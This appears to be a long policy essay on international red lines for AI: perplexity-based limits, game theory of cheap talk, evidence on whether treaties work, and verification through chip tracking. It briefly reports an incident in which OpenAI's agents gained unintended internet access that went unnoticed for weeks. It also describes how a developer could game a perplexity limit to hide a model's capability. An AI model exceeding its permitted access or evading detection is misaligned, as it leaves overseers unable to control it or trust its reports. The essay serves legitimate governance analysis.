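Google DeepMind's new wording may well be better, since a model could undermine human control without ever renting a server. Some revisions also made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025, on the day the Global Call launched, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. (OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracked five months earlier.)

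Developers learn more as a capability approaches, so revisions made for good reasons and bad ones tend to come at the same time. These changes therefore do not prove that companies rewrite rules whenever the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic's change in May 2025 is the hardest to defend, because the company narrowed the requirement just before it took effect. A government checking compliance a month later would have found that Anthropic met the standard, but not that the standard had changed.

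Developers sometimes restrain themselves when no fixed line requires it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed a release in November to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. That suggests good intentions, but it leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own progress is sufficient.

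### A common limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that might avoid both vagueness and self-assessment. He asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

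This is a temporary threshold for companies rather than a red line between states. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). But the proposal is a good test of whether a numerical limit can solve the problem Habryka described.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the one that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, then

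log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

OpenAI published its models' scores with the essay. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. The scores are log-perplexities, since perplexity cannot go below 1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 but says he does not know what they will be.

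Part of the case for using perplexity is that governments could limit general progress without first working out which dangerous skill would appear next, which critics of early bans say nobody can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of modern AI harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large amount of text. New capabilities emerge mainly as models get better at this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also observes that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

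### How the same text can get two scores

The policy researcher David Manheim found a problem on the day the essay came out. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explained that developers divide text into tokens differently and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token. A limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line than OpenAI's, even if both were equally good at predicting text.

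A tokeniser is a program that splits text using a vocabulary the developer fixes before training. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) gives the example of "Queue", which could be split into "Q", "ue" and "ue" or into "Qu", "e" and "ue". A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary might keep the word whole.

Suppose two models assign the same 60-character sentence a total log-probability of −12. Model A's tokeniser splits the sentence into 15 tokens and model B's into 20.

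| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −12 | −12 |
| Number of tokens | 15 | 20 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |
| Number of characters | 60 | 60 |
| Score per character | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.20 | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.20 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, B's developer would have to stop, while A's could continue. The models are equally good at predicting this sentence, and B scores lower only because its developer split the sentence into smaller pieces. To treat the two models alike, regulators would have to set B's limit at 0.70 × 15 ÷ 20 = 0.525.

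Measuring per character removes the difference. A limit of 0.175 per character equals 0.70 per token for A and 0.525 per token for B. Bytes, the units in which computers store text, are slightly safer, because software can count an accented letter as one character or two.

Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and, correctly, that adjusting for tokenisers would be easy. Manheim's remaining complaint was that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a common rule must be changed to be fair to them. This matters even if nobody at OpenAI intended an advantage, because people who draft technical definitions tend to start from their own systems.

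The same issue may affect OpenAI's own graph. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the concern that the graph's scores may not be corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

A developer could also make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any word containing that letter a probability of zero, so a single "zebra" in the test text would make its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, infinite. The model would then pass any rule that sets a minimum perplexity.

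Auditors would spot that trick, but others could be subtler. Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating if, for example, a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

A bigger problem is that a company can obey the limit and still make its models more capable. Perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which Anthropic and other developers train models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity), but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for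 o3.

OpenAI's graph shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at nearly the same level, although they came out almost three years apart. If governments had set a limit just above that level in 2023, OpenAI would probably have had to abandon GPT-4.5 but could still have built GPT-5.2.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He analysed 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted their perplexities for differences between tokenisers. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on an index of capabilities, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A perplexity limit would therefore slow progress by about half at most, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain. Companies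 barred from improving pretraining would presumably also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the challenges for his proposal, and he wants limits based on other measurements too. But each new measurement is another proxy, and one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues had warned that concrete lines drift away from the risk they stand for.

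### Who should update the definitions?

These problems make Segerie's technical body look necessary. If diplomats had written a per-token limit into a treaty, they might have needed every party's consent to correct a mistake that Manheim spotted within a day. Larsen and colleagues also expect that a perplexity standard would need to be amended repeatedly as companies found ways around it, and they want a third party to judge compliance.

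The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent because its members have updated its details without changing what it prohibits. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and its lists of particular chemicals help inspectors know what to look for. In 2019, the year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, the member states added Novichoks to the lists. The attack was already illegal under the general ban.

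Whaling is a discouraging precedent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, an obvious Schelling point. But the whaling convention let each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan went on whaling under such permits for decades. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's permits for its Antarctic programme were not "for purposes of scientific research". The limit had stayed at zero throughout, while Japan decided for itself what counted as an exception. The FAQ's ban on self-improvement "without explicit human authorization" has a similar gap, since it does not specify whose authorisation counts.

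A technical body can therefore correct honest mistakes and keep up with new methods, but it also gives anyone who wants a looser limit an official place to ask for one. Companies would have an advantage in making that request, because they hold most of the evidence and employ many of the experts. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a perplexity limit was in force, and could catch up very quickly once it was loosened.

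The members could make it harder to loosen a definition. They might let a simple majority tighten one but require near-unanimity to loosen it, and apply looser definitions only to models whose training had not yet begun. Anthropic narrowed its security standard a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under the second rule, it would have had to meet the original standard or delay the model.

The body could also start with broad definitions. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a way to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Their approach makes evasion harder but restricts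 more useful research. If the body has also made its definitions difficult to loosen, those that turn out too broad will take longer to correct.

The body's power would depend on the red line. It would have little to update in a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. But if the treaty banned AI that "significantly" improves itself, the body's interpretation of "significantly" would in practice determine what is prohibited.

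## Does a red line without enforcement change what states and companies do?

Critics say that a red line without enforcement, however well worded, is a gesture that governments can ignore without consequence, and that it mostly benefits those who endorse it insincerely. Fauchet (2026) wrote in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them," because a company that sets itself a stricter standard falls behind. Csernatoni (2024) made a similar complaint before the Global Call, describing the AI summits in *The AI Governance Arms Race* as "pageantry" that produced symbolic declarations and let companies choose which guidelines to follow.

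The campaign's organisers mostly agree. Segerie said the team mentioned enforcement in the letter because it knew about the historical difficulty with treaties. But the campaign's minimum goal for 2026, a UN resolution or a joint statement, would have no enforcement behind it. The two sides disagree about whether that step is worth anything by itself.

### Cheap talk

Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes.

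Cheap talk can still be credible. In one example, a company is filling a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, the company learns nothing from what she says.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when a speaker and a listener want similar but not identical things, the listener can believe only imprecise messages. An applicant who could claim any exact level of ability would always exaggerate a little. If she can only choose between "good" and "very good", she may tell the truth, because the lie would exaggerate more than she wants to. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the vaguer the messages have to be. This explains vague diplomatic language more charitably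 than critics usually do. Two governments that half trust each other might believe a general statement that both fear losing control of AI, even if neither would believe a detailed account of the other's plans.

A promise about future conduct must also be what Farrell and Rabin call "self-committing", meaning that the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. Whether a promise to respect a red line is self-committing depends on what each side gains by breaking it.

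### Two versions of the AI race

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to restrain themselves or race ahead. The table gives one side's payoffs in two games, where higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 5 |
| This side races alone | 5 | 3 |
| This side restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A promise changes none of these scores. If anything, believing the rival's promise makes racing more tempting, because racing adds 2 points when the rival holds back and only 1 when the rival races.

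The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Here a side does best by copying its rival. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint earns 5p on average and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when

5p > 2 + p, or p > 0.5

A government that thought there was a 40% chance its rival would hold back would race. If a promise raised that estimate to 60%, the government would hold back, even without inspectors or penalties.

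The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this in 1990. A side that secretly plans to race in the stag hunt gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and only 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to show restraint, so it will make the same promise an honest side would. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had merit but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

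When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, China called for keeping AI under human control and preventing lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. China may well have been sincere, but a government building such weapons would also want its rivals to give them up, so the speech alone is weak evidence of China's intentions.

### What happens when people play these games

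Economists have tested Aumann's objection on students playing for small sums, with mixed results. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), one player in each pair sent a written message before both chose. Pairs in stag hunts reached the good outcome 86% of the time with messages, and 13% to 21% of the time without them, depending on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but players cooperated only 10% of the time.

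Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that promises worked much less well. In their stag hunt, each player gained from the other's cooperation even when defecting, and both announced their intentions at the same time. Both cooperated 18.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% when they couldn't talk. Even after both had promised to cooperate, players did so less than half the time. In another version, a defector gained nothing from the other player's cooperation, so Aumann's objection didn't apply, and players kept more than 96% of mutual promises.

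The payoffs don't easily explain the difference between 86% and 18.5%, because in both the riskiest of Charness's three stag hunts and the game of Clark and colleagues, a player needed to be at least 87.5% sure the other would cooperate before cooperating made sense. One difference is that Charness had one player promise and the other listen, while the Manchester students in Clark and colleagues' game all promised at the same time. A declaration that many governments sign together looks discouragingly similar to the Manchester version.

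The students in these experiments also had no reputation to lose, because they never learned each other's names, so the experiments probably understate the effect a government's public promise can have. But the prisoner's dilemma result is so lopsided that reputation would have to matter a lot to change the outcome.

### Which game is it?

The objection that unenforced red lines are merely symbolic is therefore strong if AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and weaker if they are in a stag hunt. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if the first country to automate AI research would gain lasting military or commercial dominance, because a country that races while others hold back then gets the largest payoff, and promises are nearly worthless. It is a stag hunt if the likely result is a system that nobody can shut down, since winning the race would then bring little benefit.

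Governments' incentives can therefore differ from one red line to another. No government has an obvious use for an AI that copies itself across the internet against its developer's wishes, so a promise not to release one may only need to reassure rivals. But a government that wants to watch its citizens gains from mass surveillance whatever other governments do, so their promises give it no reason to stop.

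The players may also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose one government thinks advanced AI would escape anyone's control, but its rival is confident of controlling it. The first thinks they are in a stag hunt, while the second thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The confident rival will race, and once the worried government realises this, it will race too. Evidence that persuaded both governments of the same danger could do more to make them respect a red line than adding another signatory would.

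Enforcement changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 2 points for racing makes restraint the better choice. If the parties catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 4 points, so enforcement depends on whether anyone can verify compliance.

The parties can also punish each other without a court if they meet repeatedly and can see what the other did. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two firms that each limit production until the other cheats. With the payoffs above, a party that cheats gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, because both parties go back to racing. Restraint can hold if they expect at least one more round on average, but there may not be another round if one of them can win the race for good.

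### Do treaties change behaviour?

Most research on international promises concerns treaties, which should have more effect than declarations because they are legally binding. The broadest review, published in *PNAS* in 2022 by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, covered 224 quantitative studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Poirier answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him the title question of *Do International Treaties Work?*, and he and Hoffman summarise the review for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

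Trade and finance treaties were the exception and consistently worked. In the other areas, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body were the only design choice that seemed to help. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This finding is awkward for the Global Call, because an independent body that could only publish reports would lack enforcement powers.

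The review also found that treaties tended to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each extra government weakens the text. Agreements negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, unlike those negotiated through economic organisations. The campaign has two options for 2026, and these findings favour a joint statement by a few willing states over a resolution of the whole General Assembly.

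The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many of them too little to know whether they work. Countries may also agree to enforcement mainly where they already want a treaty to succeed, in which case their support for the treaty, rather than the enforcement, could explain its success.

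The World Health Organization's code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad is one test of whether promises with no legal force change behavior. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* asked officials and other informed people in four rich countries what had changed four years after the code was adopted. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. A similar study eleven months after adoption had found much the same.

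Human rights treaties are a harder test, because governments have few ways to punish each other for breaking them. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) analysed 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But after Hathaway accounted for other influences, such as war and economic development, ratification was often associated with worse records than expected. It seemed to be associated with better records only in full democracies.

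Hathaway's explanation is that a treaty lets a government state a position as well as accept a rule. If other countries reward the statement and nobody checks the government's conduct, ratifying can reduce pressure on a government that does not intend to change. An AI declaration could do the same for a company or country that wanted to look responsible. She does not claim to have proved that treaties cause harm, since abusive governments may be more eager to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

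Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, was more hopeful. She found that ratifying human rights treaties improved human rights on average, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Other governments contributed little to this improvement. It came mostly from citizens, who used the treaties as a "hook" for lawsuits, legislation and protest. People in stable autocracies have few chances to do this. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, similarly warn that these treaties may fail in the countries with the worst abuses.

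Countries choose which treaties to join, which complicates all these studies. If 40 countries with no plans to build self-replicating AI sign a ban and the two that are building it refuse, every signatory will comply, but the ban will have changed nothing. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often means only that a treaty required little. Earlier work by Simmons had found that an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments constrained governments, but Jana von Stein re-examined the rule in 2005 and concluded that much of the apparent effect came from the kind of country that accepted it.

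An AI system that spread across borders would harm other countries and give them a reason to retaliate, as breaking a trade rule does. A government that used AI to score its own citizens would give other countries much less reason to retaliate, as is the case when a government breaks a human rights treaty. On this evidence, an unenforced ban on social scoring would be least likely to work in the countries most likely to practise it.

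### The Seoul promises

Companies have been making promises about AI long enough for outsiders to check some of them. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework and, if it could not keep risks below the thresholds, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies were to detail their thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

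Twelve of the 20 signatories kept their promise to publish a framework, which is about the easiest kind of promise a company can make and one that outsiders can check in minutes. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the other eight in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. One of them, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had by then also signed the Global Call.

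Even 12 out of 20 overstates what the promise achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise can have prompted nine at most. It probably did prompt some of those. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, within days of the French summit, which suggests that a public deadline influenced them even though nobody could fine them for missing it.

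It is much harder to tell whether the frameworks affect what companies build. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more damaging finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Segerie, whose campaign cites Seoul as a foundation, has himself called the red lines there "largely vague" and not yet possible to implement.

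Companies have kept the promise to stop less well than the promise to publish. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and the Seoul text gave other signatories no way to hold the company to it. This is much what the prisoner's dilemma predicts for a company that fears losing to less careful rivals.

### The White House Accord

The latest large promise is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

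The administration has since made the accord more specific. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The deadlines improve on Seoul because by New Year anyone will be able to ask six named companies who their auditor is. But the companies are supposed to have auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may choose and pay an auditor before anyone knows what the audit must cover. An audit can also find that a company followed all its own procedures while building something dangerous, and neither deadline requires a company to rule anything out.

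Some of this is also easy to promise, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety teams long before September. Those teams are therefore not evidence that the accord changed anything. Better evidence would be a company delaying a model it wanted to release because of an auditor's finding. Companies may still take the accord more seriously than its legal status suggests, since breaking it would disappoint a president whose government buys their products and regulates their exports.

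### What a declaration can still do

Proponents answer that promises without enforcement often come before enforceable ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took this view at Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that he welcomed the companies' commitments, especially the one to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said governments would need to back them with formal regulation.

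Voluntary commitments have to some extent become enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build on the companies' frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that don't follow the frameworks they publish. The companies' voluntary documents had given legislators something concrete to require. A fine of that size is small for a company with billions in revenue, but the company now faces a legal penalty for breaking its promise.

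International law usually develops slowly. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two binding covenants based on it did not take effect until 1976. Diplomats might consider it a success if a declaration on AI led to a treaty in 28 years, but that would be too late to help against self-replicating AI if it arrives in 2027, the campaign's median forecast.

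A declaration can also give critics at home a standard to cite. In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding but included a promise to respect human rights. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group in 1976 to monitor compliance, and dissidents in Czechoslovakia cited their government's commitments in Charter 77. Simmons cites this "Helsinki effect" as a sign that non-binding agreements can raise expectations too, although only binding ones let citizens in some countries go to court. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* describes a "paradox of empty promises" in which governments often ratify rights treaties for show, but civil society then uses the same norms to improve governments' behavior.

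For AI, the critics would include journalists, legislators and the companies' own employees. They can cite a red line only if they know someone has crossed it. Czechoslovak dissidents knew when the police had arrested their friends, but very few people would know that a company had trained a forbidden model for internal use, and those who did might be bound by confidentiality agreements. This reply therefore works best for uses of AI that the public can see or that employees can safely report.

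Proponents also argue that making a promise publicly makes it more embarrassing to break openly. If they are right, the promise is not really cheap talk, because it changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the embarrassment would have to outweigh the 2 points a government gains by racing while its rival holds back. That seems plausible if the advantage from racing is small, but hard to believe if it is decisive. Embarrassment also depends on people recognising the breach, so a government could avoid much of it by acting secretly or disputing the red line's definition.

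Fauchet gives one example of a successful global limit: no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No court enforces this limit, but nuclear powers have had to expect retaliation, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a norm can achieve without a threat behind it. A country that broke an AI red line would face no comparable threat unless other governments arranged one.

### Are 300 media mentions a success?

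Segerie has made a more modest claim for the Global Call. Habryka had grown less confident that the project was good, and Segerie replied that about 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized".

Coverage only has influence if it changes what voters, officials or executives do, and Segerie himself doubted that public opinion was having much effect. When a commenter suggested that things would change if ordinary people gave up AI, he replied that surveys showed many people were already against it, but that "nothing seems to happen currently". If that opposition had so little effect, it isn't obvious why 300 articles would have much more.

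The best evidence for his view is diplomatic. Bengio presented the call to the Security Council the week it launched, and by Segerie's count almost all the members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines. But some of that support would have existed anyway, since António Guterres began asking in 2023, two years before the letter, for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Events such as the Hugging Face break-in also seem to prompt legislators to act faster than letters do.

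Poirier and Hoffman offer the campaign some support. They report that studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact from its signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments through persuasion and social pressure, before the law applies. If so, a campaign that got governments talking could matter even without a treaty. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign once they had already decided to change.

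Segerie's claim would be more convincing if officials who had ignored red lines before September 2025 began citing the call when they proposed rules, or if a company cited it when declining to build something. Some of the organisers expected to finish the project within ten days of the French summit in February 2025, but it took them until September. That is a reasonable amount of time for a first step towards enforceable rules, but a long time if the only result was press coverage.

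## Could a red line on AI be verified and enforced?

Declarations provide no way to catch or punish violations, and critics doubt that a treaty on AI could do either. An AI model is a file, so its owner can copy it and hide the copy on an ordinary-looking server. Inspectors have to test the model to learn what it can do, because they can't tell by looking at the file, and tests miss some capabilities. Governments are unlikely to let foreigners inspect military laboratories or companies whose secrets are worth billions. Even if inspectors caught the United States or China breaking the rules, no court or police force could make either country stop.

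### When does cheating pay?

A government tempted to cheat will compare what it would gain with what it would lose if others found out. Call the gain G, the penalty F and the chance of detection d. Cheating does not pay when

dF > G

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, detection has to be likelier than one in four. (This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If the others could also take it away, anything above one in five would do.)

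Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating, so critics who show that some violations would go unnoticed haven't shown that a ban would fail. But deterrence only works on governments that weigh the risk of being caught and decide that cheating isn't worth it. If the chance of detection is 30%, a government that cheats anyway has a 70% chance of going undetected.

The condition also assumes that the penalty arrives in time. If inspectors eventually catch 60% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 40 = 24, more than twice the gain of 10. But if cheating can produce a decisive lead, and inspectors catch only a third of those violations (20% of the total) before then, the expected penalty falls to 8, which is less than the gain. A decisive lead might also be worth much more than 10. If it were worth 50, even certain and immediate detection would not deter anyone, because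 the penalty is only 40.

The Hugging Face incident suggests how slow detection can be. Almost eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access by OpenAI's agents and the alert that led to their discovery, even though OpenAI owned the computers and all the logs. Foreign inspectors would have less information to work with.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to respond to cheating shrinks while an agreement is in force. In the model, two countries pause frontier AI development, one of them six months behind the other, but both keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. If it waited two years, it would have far more computing power and need only 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring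 costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

These dates come from an illustrative scenario in which Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and chooses each country's payoffs. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it applies to any red line that forbids a capability without limiting the chips that could produce it, because the parties would be getting closer to being able to violate it successfully even while they all complied.

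### A treaty, national laws and an inspectorate

The FAQ from the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes three layers of enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, so companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems and punish violators. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would develop auditing methods and check compliance independently.

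Other papers describe the international layer in more detail. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an agency that would monitor national regulators, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving more power to a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause development above a computing threshold if the risks were unacceptable.

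The national layer is the most realistic, because governments already license and fine companies, but much of it doesn't exist yet. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what Britain lacks, including statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on what companies do with models internally, and a power to stop. The British government therefore lacks many of the powers it would need to help a treaty inspector.

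The IAEA is an awkward model for AI. Its inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, which, unlike software, cannot be copied. More importantly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not give them access to the weapons programmes of the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the two leading AI countries. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the kind of state that the IAEA mostly does not inspect. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

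The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is a better precedent. It provided for American and Soviet inspectors to visit each other's missile bases, which shows that great powers will sometimes admit their rivals. But AI inspections carry a security risk that counting missiles does not, because an inspector who obtains a model's weights has the model. Gan's calculation includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not this risk, so it may make an agreement look easier than it is.

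### Finding the chips

When critics say that software is easy to hide, proponents' best reply is that AI also depends on hardware, which is hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that people can easily copy data and algorithms, but that large-scale AI development also needs chips and data centres, which outsiders can detect, count and withhold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job of monitoring AI chips into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and making sure that the chips inspectors know about do nothing forbidden. Tracking new chips looks feasible because production depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the necessary lithography machines.

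Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips, although Epoch did not try to find small data centres.

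Satellites can help find large data centres because chips get hot. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

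What a government could do with such a site depends on where the red line is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, a hidden site would reach the limits in roughly these times:

| Limit on a training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
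|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Inspectors would have years to find a 10,000-chip site before it exceeded the loosest limit, but only about a weekend before it exceeded the strictest. The limits that are easiest to enforce therefore allow the most powerful models. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to produce the same dangerous capability, and governments will have to lower the limit to keep that capability out of reach, making enforcement harder.

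### Checking what the chips are doing

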